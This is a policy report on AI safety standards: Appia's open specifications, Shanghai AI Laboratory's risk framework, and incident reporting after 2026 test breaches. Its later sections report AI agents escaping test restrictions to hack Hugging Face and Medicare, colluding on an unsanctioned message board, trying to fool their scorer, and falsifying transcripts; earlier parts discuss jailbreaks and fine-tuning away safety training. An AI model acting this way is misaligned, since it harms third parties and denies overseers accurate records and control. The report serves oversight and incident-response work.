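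A government institute can keep such material secret and use it on several companies' models. OpenAI credits UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with concrete improvements to its systems. But the testing itself can still be unsafe. Some cyber tests are run with a model's safeguards deliberately lowered, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests at two outside partners.

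## The Appia Foundation's open specifications

Anyone can use OpenAI's playbook, but a competitor may distrust a standard that OpenAI wrote. The Appia Foundation offers a more neutral place to write one. The Linux Foundation, the non-profit behind many large open-source projects, launched Appia on 17 June 2026 to write open specifications for assessing AI systems. A company could use these specifications to show that its AI meets obligations under laws, contracts or industry codes.

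### Thirteen founders, without Anthropic

The Linux Foundation's launch announcement (2026) lists thirteen initial members, which the Appia Foundation groups by their role in the AI supply chain.

| Role | Initial members |
|---|---|
| Suppliers of models, platforms and computing technology | Arm, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Companies that use AI in their products and services | Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric, Siemens |
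| Companies that test, assess or certify AI systems | Naaia, Nemko |
| Insurers | Armilla AI |

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's other three members, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, are not on the list, and neither is xAI. OPAQUE (2026), which sells technology for running AI on confidential data, announced in July that it had joined Appia. Appia plans to publish its specifications for free, so Anthropic could follow them without joining, but it would have no vote on what they require.

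The members write the specifications themselves, and Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* points out that they will also have to follow them. Appia plans to add an advisory board with people from universities, governments and civil society.

Appia published a white paper at its launch. A roadmap from Nemko Digital (2026), part of a testing company that co-founded Appia, gave August as the date for a full version of the paper and detailed specifications. It isn't clear whether either came out on time. Appia's launch materials describe how the specifications should fit together but contain no finished criteria.

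### Votes, patents and secrets

Appia's legal home is the Joint Development Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The Joint Development Foundation gives competitors ready-made agreements so that they can start writing a specification without first negotiating the terms of a new organisation. Each project becomes a separate legal entity with its own members and rules.

The Joint Development Foundation's agreement for another project, the Trust over IP Foundation, shows how this works. Appia may have chosen different options, but it has the same three levels of membership. Steering members can join the committee that runs the project. General members can join every working group but not that committee. Contributors can join only the working groups that the committee opens to them, and they cannot take part in formal votes. In the Trust over IP project, steering and general members must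 also join the Linux Foundation and sign a sponsorship agreement.

The committee tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a proposal needs the support of three-quarters of the members who attended at least half of the last four meetings. Each company has one vote, however many people it sends. If all thirteen of Appia's founders sat on the committee and attended regularly, a proposal would need ten votes, so Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would need a fourth company to block it. On a committee of eight, a proposal would need six votes, and the three could block it by themselves.

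Each working group must choose its copyright and patent rules before it starts drafting. One copyright option lets anyone reuse the text if they credit the source. The patent options range from royalty-free licences to no licence at all, so a specification that anyone can read could still require separate patent licences to implement. A member can't avoid its patent promises by quitting at the last minute, because they generally still cover patents relevant to any draft that existed 45 days before the member left.

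Some of Appia's specifications will also refer to documents that ISO and other bodies publish under their own terms. A company may have to buy those documents to follow such a specification in full.

According to the Joint Development Foundation, only organisations that accept a project's licensing terms can become members, but individuals can join public discussions or contribute as invited experts.

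For a frontier developer's safety team, the most important rule in the agreement is that nothing a member discloses in a working group is confidential, even if the member marks it as such. Other members still need approval before making it public. If OpenAI brought an unpublished jailbreak to a meeting, Google could use what it learned. Such findings are much safer to share under the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement.

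The agreement also doesn't require members to sell products based on the project's work. A company could apparently help write Appia's specifications and never apply them to its own models.

### Two layers, divided by role

Appia divides its specifications into two layers. The Requirements and Guidance layer sets out what a company has to do, and the Assessment Enablement layer explains how to check that the company has done it.

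As an invented example, the first layer might require a model supplier to report the tools, budget and number of attempts for every test of hacking ability. The second might then require an assessor to pick five tests at random, compare the report with the logs, and fail the supplier if any figure were missing or wrong. Appia wants both layers because, with only the first, one assessor might read the logs while another accepted the supplier's word, and their verdicts would not be comparable.

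Appia wants to turn the general requirements of existing standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for an organisation's AI management system, into criteria that an assessor can apply to a particular system. It doesn't intend to replace those standards. Passing would be a technical result, and regulators or courts would still decide whether the company had obeyed the law.

The specifications will also be modular, so each company has to meet only the criteria for the part of a system it controls. Clubic gives the example of an AI recruitment tool. One company develops the language model, a second adapts it to evaluate job applicants, a contractor connects it to the employer's software, and the employer's staff configure it. If a rejected applicant asks how the tool reached its decision, none of the four can give a full answer alone. Appia's specifications are supposed to name the parts of the system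 and make one company responsible for each.

Other groups already divide AI audits this way. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) covers companies that train and distribute models. Its companion, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, covers companies that build applications.

Appia has not decided whether it will run certification itself. It promises only the criteria. A certification scheme also needs rules on who may assess a system, how often, and what happens if the system fails. The Steering Committee will decide whether to write or own such schemes. If it leaves them to others, two certifiers could apply the same criteria with different strictness.

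Armilla argues in *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems* (Dawson, 2026) that AI certification should follow the model that ISO's committee on conformity assessment has established for other industries.

### How much evidence pass-through could save

Evidence pass-through means that a company can reuse proof its supplier has already produced, while remaining responsible for how it uses the model.

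Suppose five suppliers each offer one model, and 200 deployers each build a service on one of them. Each service has to meet 50 criteria, 30 for the model and 20 for the application. If every deployer arranges a complete assessment, assessors make 200 × 50 = 10,000 checks. With pass-through, they assess each model only once, so they make 5 × 30 = 150 model checks and 200 × 20 = 4,000 application checks. The total is 4,150, almost 59 percent fewer.

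The savings come entirely from the model criteria, because assessors check each one five times instead of 200. But some of these criteria may depend on how a deployer uses the model. If ten of the 30 do, assessors have to check those ten again for every service.

| Arrangement | Checks of the model | Checks of the application | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every deployer arranges a full assessment | 200 × 30 = 6,000 | 200 × 20 = 4,000 | 10,000 |
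| All 30 model criteria pass through | 5 × 30 = 150 | 200 × 20 = 4,000 | 4,150 |
| Only 20 model criteria pass through | 5 × 20 + 200 × 10 = 2,100 | 200 × 20 = 4,000 | 6,100 |

The saving then falls to 39 percent. All these figures are invented, and the number of checks is a poor measure of the work involved. Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon may take weeks, while an assessor might confirm in an hour that an employer has a complaints procedure. Pass-through would be most valuable for the long, specialised tests that most deployers could not run themselves.

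Pass-through also spreads mistakes. If an assessor wrongly passes a model that 40 deployers use, all 40 inherit the error, whereas one of 40 separate assessments might have caught it.

### Criteria that depend on use

The recruitment tool shows which kinds of evidence a deployer could reuse.

| Possible criterion | Can the employer rely on the model supplier's evidence? |
|---|---|
| The supplier protects the model's weights from theft | Yes |
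| The model resists known jailbreaks | Only if the employer uses the same version with the same filters |
| The tool gives equally qualified men and women similar scores | No, because the result depends on how the second company adapted the model and what the employer asks it to look for |
| A recruiter reviews every rejection | No, because only the employer controls this |

The second criterion is the most relevant to severe risks. Suppose a supplier shows that its model refuses 99 percent of requests for help with cyberattacks. A deployer then trains the model further on its own data, gives it access to a company network and removes a filter that blocked legitimate security work. The supplier's figure no longer applies to the system in use, so somebody has to repeat the test.

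Dawson makes a similar point about insurance. To set a price, an insurer needs to know how likely each kind of failure is and how much it would cost. Dawson argues that neither figure can come from a benchmark score or a company's governance policy, because both figures depend on how the system behaves in use. An insurer could still reuse a supplier's evidence, but it would also need information about the application.

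### Proof of what actually ran

Even if a deployer changes nothing, its customers need a way to know that it is running the version the assessor examined. A separate specification called TRACE could help. OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research organisation, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation in August (Linux Foundation, 2026).

TRACE uses security features built into computer chips to produce a record of how an AI system ran. The record covers the software, the policies in force, the types of data involved and the tools the AI used. Anyone who receives the record can check cryptographically that it is genuine, without trusting the company that ran the system. In the recruitment example, it could show that the employer used the approved version of the model with the required filter switched on, but finding out whether the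 filter worked would still take a test.

The Linux Foundation reports almost 135,000 downloads of TRACE within ten weeks of its introduction in June. That shows interest, but one company's automated systems can download the same software many times, so the figure doesn't measure how many companies use it. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose participants include OpenAI, is hosting the technical work.

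### How SPDX and OpenChain became ISO standards

Appia expects that some of its specifications may eventually become formal international standards. Two earlier Linux Foundation projects, SPDX and OpenChain, have already done this.

SPDX is a format for listing a piece of software's components and their licences. Its developers released version 1.0 in 2011, and ISO and IEC published version 2.2.1 as ISO/IEC 5962 in 2021. OpenChain sets requirements for how a company manages the open-source software it uses. Its first version came out in 2016, and OpenChain became ISO/IEC 5230 in December 2020.

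The Joint Development Foundation submitted OpenChain in 2020 through a procedure for existing specifications, and ISO and IEC published it within the year. Writing the specification, persuading companies to use it and fixing the problems they found took longer than the formal approval.

Companies had practical reasons to adopt both SPDX and OpenChain. A carmaker's software may contain open-source code from dozens of suppliers, and the carmaker can face legal trouble if one of them ignored a licence. With SPDX, every supplier can send the same kind of list instead of filling in a different form for each customer. OpenChain lets a company certify itself for free, and large customers could then ask their suppliers to do the same. In 2021 the US government also began pushing its software suppliers to provide lists of components, which gave companies another reason to use SPDX.

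Both projects are encouraging precedents for evidence pass-through because they help companies send reliable information down a supply chain, but they are weaker precedents for frontier safety. A company that adopts SPDX loses almost nothing if its rival does not, while a developer that delays a model for extra testing may lose customers. It is also much easier to check whether a list includes a licence than whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Ten years, or even four, would be very slow for specifications about frontier models, although developers could use a draft long before ISO approved it.

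### Can Appia carry frontier practices?

At the launch, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said that Appia could turn "emerging frontier AI practices into open specifications and technical standards". OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies parts of its Preparedness Framework to specific legal obligations, such as risk assessment, model reporting, security and incident response. Since the launch, OpenAI has said that it wants Appia to make such practices work across companies and countries. National institutes that test models would then share a technical language, so they could trust each other's results.

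Appia's published scope doesn't rule this out. Its specifications will cover models and processes as well as finished applications, and can draw on established frameworks in addition to ISO standards. But the other founders seem to have different priorities. Twelve of the thirteen founders provided statements for the launch, and only OpenAI's mentioned frontier AI, although Google's referred to "global AI safety standards". Appia's executive director, Craig Shank, spoke about decisions on loans, schools and jobs. Clubic reports that one workstream already covers the EU's AI Act, which has rules both for high-risk uses such as recruitment and for the most capable models.

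Some frontier practices would fit Appia's design well. An assessor can check whether a developer reported how many attempts a model had, whether it tested the final version, and whether it followed its own procedure for approving a release. The EU code of practice would be a good source for such criteria, because Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it and already have to produce the relevant documents.

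Agreeing on risk thresholds would be much harder. Appia's main task is to make existing obligations checkable, but NIST, ISO and the EU code all let each company decide how much risk to accept. Two developers with very different limits could therefore pass the same assessment. To prevent this, Appia's members would have to agree on a limit themselves, which the Frontier Model Forum has not managed to do with fewer companies and a narrower focus.

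Pass-through also fits a supply chain better than the race among developers, because it sends evidence from a supplier to its customers, and Google is OpenAI's competitor. Appia has not explained who besides the customer would see the evidence. Google could learn whether OpenAI had adopted an expensive safeguard if developers published their results, but it would learn little if only customers received them. A model that a developer uses only internally has no customers to ask for evidence, even if it is the developer's most capable model.

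Customers could still give Appia a penalty for cutting corners, which the Frontier Model Forum lacks. If companies such as Mastercard and Siemens refused to buy models without proof of conformity, a developer that cut corners would lose sales, and that loss could serve as the penalty in the earlier game. Insurers could add to the pressure by charging more when evidence of conformity is poor.

However, customers mostly care about harm to themselves. A bank has good reason to ask whether a model leaks data or makes mistakes about loans, but less reason to pay for proof that the model won't help a stranger grow a pathogen. An insurer that covers the bank's losses has similar interests. Cyberattacks are a partial exception, because a bank that buys a model may also be the victim of someone who misuses it.

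Appia may also be unable to solve the problem that made OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores so hard to compare. Under the agreement for the Trust over IP project, a specification can't require anyone to use particular source code or a particular dataset. If Appia has the same rule, it could specify the tools, budget and number of attempts for a test, but it could not require a common evaluation harness or set of questions.

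## Shanghai AI Laboratory's open risk framework

No Chinese company is among Appia's founders or the Frontier Model Forum's members. A Chinese developer that wants to compare its safeguards with an American rival's therefore has to rely mostly on published documents. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety and governance group based in Beijing and Singapore, published one such document, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, in July 2025. They offer it to developers in general, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks each cover only their own company.

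Version 2.0 followed in July 2026. In November, Concordia AI and Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, published a companion, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), which adapts version 2.0 to models whose weights anyone can download. Developers lose control of these models once they release them.

Anyone can download these documents for free. The laboratory has also put two software tools on GitHub, according to its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* website. One of them, DeepSafe, contains more than 25 datasets and includes benchmarks from the laboratory's own evaluations, so a rival can run some of the same tests. Outsiders have less influence over the text. Concordia AI held workshops on the companion in Paris and Shanghai and took comments from foreign researchers, but it doesn't describe a formal vote or consensus process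 like those at ISO or Appia.

### From warning signs to a decision

The framework has six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing risks, evaluating them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. Each threshold pairs a red line, which marks an outcome the framework defines as unacceptable, with a yellow line, which is an early warning that a developer should strengthen its safeguards. Version 2.0 has red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control over a model.

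The laboratory grades risks on scales of severity and likelihood. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues estimate both by looking at four things:

- deployment environment: where people use the model and under what controls
- threat source: who or what could cause the harm
- enabling capability: what the model can do if someone strips out its safeguards
- societal resilience: how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it

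A model crosses a threshold when the first three together create more risk than society can absorb. For example, a model that can help design dangerous DNA sequences might stay below the threshold if every company that makes DNA to order screens its customers' requests, and cross it if few do. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement and give no formula, so two safety teams could agree on every test score and still disagree about whether a model crosses the threshold. They also don't specify whose resilience counts, which matters because people in every country can download an open-weight model on the same day.

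The judgement puts the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | General rule | Rule for open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard measures | Publish the weights, document the model and monitor its effects |
| Yellow | Deploy only with stronger safeguards and authorisation | Release in stages, restrict access, or offer the model through an API while deciding about the weights |
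| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend or postpone the release and reassess the model |

Open weights make the biggest difference in the yellow zone. There, version 2.0 relies on checking users' identities, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where customers deploy it. A developer can do none of this for a copy running on someone else's computer. Tse and colleagues therefore want lower capability thresholds for open-weight models, so a developer might be able to sell access to a model but not publish its weights. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer cannot recall it.

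### Seven areas of testing

The laboratory has published two rounds of evaluations under the framework, called F1.0 and F1.5. These are test reports rather than versions of the framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presented F1.0 in July 2025, and Concordia AI ran its biological and chemical tests. F1.5 followed in February 2026 and updated five of the seven areas.

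| Area | What the tests examine | Updated in F1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Hacking puzzles and autonomous attacks | Yes |
| Biology and chemistry | Hazardous knowledge, and finding faults in laboratory protocols | No |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Whether a conversation with the model changes the opinions of people or other models | Yes |
| Scheming | Dishonesty under pressure, and deliberately doing badly on tests | Yes |
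| Uncontrolled AI research | AI research and development outside the intended controls | Yes |
| Self-replication | Whether a model can copy itself, and whether it tends to | Yes |
| Fraud by several agents | Collusion and fraud in social systems | No |

F1.0 covered Chinese and American models, and none crossed a red line. None reached the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the green zone for self-replication and scheming, though some reasoning models were in the yellow zone. For persuasion, most models were in the yellow zone because they were good at changing people's minds. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and it wanted more detailed threat modelling before drawing a firmer conclusion.

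These results describe models from mid-2025 and are weak evidence about today's. The F1.5 report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added 17 harder scenarios to the laboratory's test of autonomous hacking. It also introduced a method that automatically finds and patches vulnerabilities by pitting attackers against defenders.

Concordia AI runs a separate monitoring platform for frontier models. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter. By August the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed what Concordia AI called a key threshold. A rise in an index can reflect more capable models, weaker safeguards or harder tests. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform in July, so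 indices from before and after the launch may not be directly comparable.

### What an outsider can learn from testing a rival's model

The Shanghai laboratory can test a model that OpenAI sells without an agreement with OpenAI, by sending requests through the API and counting how often the model helps. But a refusal may mean that the model lacks the ability, that it was trained to refuse, or that a separate filter blocked the answer. A rival deciding whether to copy an expensive filter would need to know which of these caused the refusal.

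A test that finds no problems also shows less than it seems to. Suppose the testers make 300 independent attempts at a jailbreak and all of them fail. If such attempts worked 1 percent of the time, the probability of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the success rate is below 1 percent for attempts like their own, but not for a better method that an attacker might invent.

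Tse and colleagues similarly argue that testing for dangerous abilities only by sending a model questions and reading its answers sets a lower bound on what it can do. To get closer to the worst case, testers have to modify the model, for example by training it further on harmful material. Some frontier models can also detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

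Open weights make these deeper tests possible because an American safety team can download a Chinese model, train it on harmful examples and see how much dangerous ability it has once it no longer refuses. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that a small number of such examples can undo a model's safety training, and another study in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model.

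OpenAI and Anthropic can examine the safeguards inside a Chinese model with published weights without asking permission, whereas Chinese developers can test closed American models only from the outside. But the weights don't reveal how a company decided to release the model, what it filtered from the training data, or what its unreleased models can do.

### Translating a biological threshold

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model with "High" biological capability, which is roughly what the Shanghai framework requires in the yellow zone. But OpenAI's label describes what the model can do, while the Shanghai zone also depends on who can access the model, under what controls, and how well society is prepared.

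Concordia AI staff helped describe this problem in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which they worked on with researchers at Oxford, MIT, Stanford and elsewhere. The paper notes that developers mostly use capability as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm.

If OpenAI published its tasks, tools and scores, Z.ai could use them to estimate its own model's capability, but it would still have to judge the other three factors itself. Translating in the opposite direction is harder. If a Chinese developer announced only that a model was in the yellow zone for biology, OpenAI couldn't tell whether the model was unusually capable or the developer was worried about poor screening of DNA orders.

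The baselines also differ, since OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Tse and colleagues recommend comparing an open-weight model with the tools and proprietary models that already exist. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of novices complete a difficult laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 38 percent with models already on the market, and 40 percent with a new model. The new model adds 30 percentage points to OpenAI's baseline, which could well count as meaningful help. It adds only two points to what models already on the market provide, so the developer could argue that releasing it would make little difference. Two honest teams could therefore run the same trial and make opposite decisions.

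Tse and colleagues recognise that, under their approach, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one even if each release looks acceptable, so they want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. OpenAI's fixed baseline captures that accumulation automatically, but it can't show how much difference one more release would make. A safety team that reported its results against both baselines would give a foreign reader much more useful information.

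### Who has adopted it

Z.ai is the clearest example of another developer adopting the framework. In November 2025 it had no safety framework of its own, so the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) had nothing from Z.ai to compare with the policies of five American companies. A year later Z.ai had co-written the companion, which adopts the red and yellow lines of version 2.0.

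Z.ai has also released a model in the way the companion recommends for the yellow zone. In August 2026, citing dual-use risks, it gave GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners for testing in controlled settings. It then widened access and added an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as an example of staged release but don't report which zone the model was in or what test result would have stopped the release. Z.ai made these decisions three months before the companion came out, so they don't show that the framework changed its behaviour. Nor does Z.ai promise in the document to follow the companion's recommendations for every future model.

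No other developer, Chinese or foreign, appears to have adopted the framework or publicly responded to its test results. The Tsinghua University web page of Bowen Zhou, a co-author of F1.0, describes the work by Chen and colleagues as "adopted by international AI safety institutions" but doesn't name any.

Chinese developers have other texts to choose from. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate framework for evaluating frontier risks, with most of the work coming from institutes in Beijing. The more important alternative is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), written by China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The document has its own principles for grading risks and a separate framework for AI agents. A Chinese company that can follow only one of these texts will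 probably choose the one its regulator helped to shape.

### What can cross the border in public

The companion is good evidence that published safety research can reach a rival country without any agreement between the companies. To estimate the worst that someone could do with an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues draw on a study in which OpenAI deliberately trained such a model for biological and cyber misuse. They also cite Anthropic's research on removing hazardous material from training data, which they consider one of the most durable defences for open weights, and the Frontier Model Forum's list of safeguards against biological misuse. Z.ai can use all of this work even though it can't join the Forum's confidential exchange.

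There is less evidence of borrowing in the other direction, and politics may be part of the reason. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Brian Tse, Concordia AI's founder, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks of AI but frame and prioritise them differently. But in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) called for slower development, the state newspaper China Daily described this as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared their proposed coordination to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list.

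Some people in the Chinese industry want more than open documents. At a seminar in July, Pan Jianfeng, chief scientist of the security company 360 Group, called for a single international system of AI benchmarks whose results countries would recognise, according to *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI global* (2026), an article in Global Times, another state newspaper. An unnamed security expert at the seminar accused Western governments of double standards. Anthropic had just acknowledged hiding tracking code in its programming tool, Claude Code, to stop others from copying its models. Mutual recognition would require each side to accept tests run by the other, which would be difficult for companies that suspect each other of copying or spying.

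Open publication also works badly for the most urgent findings. If Z.ai discovered a jailbreak that worked on both GLM and Claude, it could use the framework to explain how serious the problem was, but not safely publish the prompt that Anthropic would need. Tse and colleagues recommend shared systems for early warning and incident response but don't set one up. Z.ai could contact Anthropic privately, but no contract would limit what either company did with the information.

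## Incident reporting and the test-environment breaches of 2026

Incident reporting covers what a developer tells others after something goes wrong, while most standards for frontier AI cover what it does before releasing a model. In 2026, AI models from four rival developers broke into outside organisations' computers, mostly during safety tests. The breaches showed how slowly victims, governments and competitors can learn about a failure.

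### Who tells whom

In an issue brief from May 2026, two months before the first of these breaches became public, the Frontier Model Forum distinguished three activities that people often confuse.

| Activity | Who tells whom | When | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Developers, researchers and governments tell each other | All the time, ideally before any harm | To learn about dangers early |
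| Incident reporting | A developer tells a public authority, usually because it has to | After an event that meets set criteria, by a deadline | To show the authority what is going wrong |
| Incident response | The developer's staff work with victims and outside specialists | As soon as someone notices the incident | To stop the harm and repair the damage |

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers during a test. The developer then has three tasks: to stop the test and help the hospital secure its systems, to report the breach to a regulator, and to share what it learned so that rivals can look for the same behaviour in their own tests. A company can do one of these well and neglect the other two.

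The Forum wants companies to share near misses and odd behaviour voluntarily, not in mandatory reports, because too many minor cases would hide the serious ones. It also warns that companies will tell each other less if doing so automatically obliges them to tell a regulator. The Forum's members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in narrow reporting duties. But the number of reports could be enormous. Axios reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had exceeded acceptable limits, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

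### The breaches and their disclosure

The best-known breach happened in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI meant to keep the tests offline, but the models got around the restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

A simpler mistake caused a separate group of breaches. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, had left its test machines connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described a simulation. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google attacked real systems. Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular later confirmed all four companies had disclosed the same problem.

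| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When others found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it; OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | After 21 July, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July |
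| OpenAI's models in Irregular's tests | May | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta's model and another company | May | Late July, from Irregular | 5 August |
| Google's Gemini and three company systems | May | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September |
| OpenAI's agent and Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September; the prime minister told the public on 23 September |

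The May dates come from Constantin, who puts all the Irregular incidents in that month, although Anthropic traced its earliest one to April.

OpenAI disclosed its two most serious cases at very different speeds. It told Hugging Face and the public within about a day of linking its agents to the attack. It told the Australian government about the Medicare breach at least 29 days after recording it internally. One possible reason for the difference is that Hugging Face had already announced the attack and gone to the police, so somebody was looking for the culprit, while nobody in Australia knew that a breach had happened.

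Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI emailed its warning at 2:42 am to a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. A reporting deadline alone would not have prevented the delay after the email was sent, because OpenAI also needed to know whom to tell.

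### Would an earlier warning have helped?

Companies can report an incident only after someone detects it. Anthropic did not find its first incident until it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure in July. If someone had reported the incident in April, Irregular could have disconnected its machines before the May tests. Two of the three organisations Anthropic had breached hadn't noticed the intrusion, according to The State of AI, a minor news site.

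Random checks would probably not have detected it either. If each of Anthropic's three incidents involved a single run, a reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2 percent chance of finding any of them. Anthropic learned what to search for from OpenAI's disclosure and published its results nine days later. This is the best evidence from 2026 that one developer's report can improve a rival's safety work.

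OpenAI could have sent a similar warning much earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages without permission and reaching the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. If OpenAI had passed them on in May, Anthropic could have begun its review about eight weeks sooner. OpenAI might also have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

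By 8 July OpenAI had told the maker of the affected software about one of the flaws its agents had exploited. Software companies have long reported such flaws to each other, but OpenAI had no equally reliable routine for reporting dangerous behavior by its models, even to its own managers.

All four companies in the Irregular incidents belong to the Frontier Model Forum and had signed its information-sharing agreement, but no public evidence shows that they warned each other privately. The known warnings came from OpenAI's public statement, to which Anthropic responded, and from Irregular, which alerted OpenAI on 29 July. Meta also learned of its breach from Irregular, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. The agreement is confidential, so some private warnings may have gone unreported. But a contractor's badly configured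 test machine doesn't clearly fit any of the agreement's three categories of finding, so the companies may not have thought to use the agreement.

Only Irregular could see the whole pattern. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that on 7 August the company declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients. It now says it told the relevant developers in late July, so it presumably already knew about Google. The public didn't learn about Google for another six weeks. A shared standard would therefore also have to cover contractors that several developers use.

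Better monitoring can greatly shorten the delay. When OpenAI's models went beyond the limits of a test at the UK AI Security Institute on 28 July, the institute noticed unusual data transfers and contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI estimates that if its own monitoring system had been running on the July tests, it would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

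### METR's investigation

OpenAI invited METR to study how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board that OpenAI never intended them to have. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and took part anyway. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated,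 so a company that relied entirely on such records could get a misleading account of an incident.

METR's account differs somewhat from OpenAI's report, which came out the same day. OpenAI identifies agents looking for solutions online as a main cause. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. This matters for prevention because securing the answers better would not stop an agent trying to learn how the scoring works.

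METR's investigation gives far more detail about the agents than a standard incident report would, but a standard report would cover matters that METR could not. OpenAI set the review period, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. METR also did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, which it had not seen before publication.

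OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. If companies had to accept investigations, they could not use that worry as leverage.

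OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data. But another company could refuse such an investigation or agree only to a narrower one.

### What the law requires

The EU code and California's SB 53 already contain incident duties, while Australia announced its plans on 10 November 2026. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists what the Australian government has left undecided.

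| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | Australia's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death; serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach | Injury or death from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of weights; catastrophic harm; deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | An "incident", not yet defined |
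| Deadline | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | "Rapidly" |
| Recipient | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | The Australian government |
| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect confidential information | Exempt from public-records requests; the state publishes anonymised annual summaries from 2027 | Undecided |

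The EU code partly addresses the Forum's concern that companies can't explain an incident within a few days. It calls for a short first report, updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

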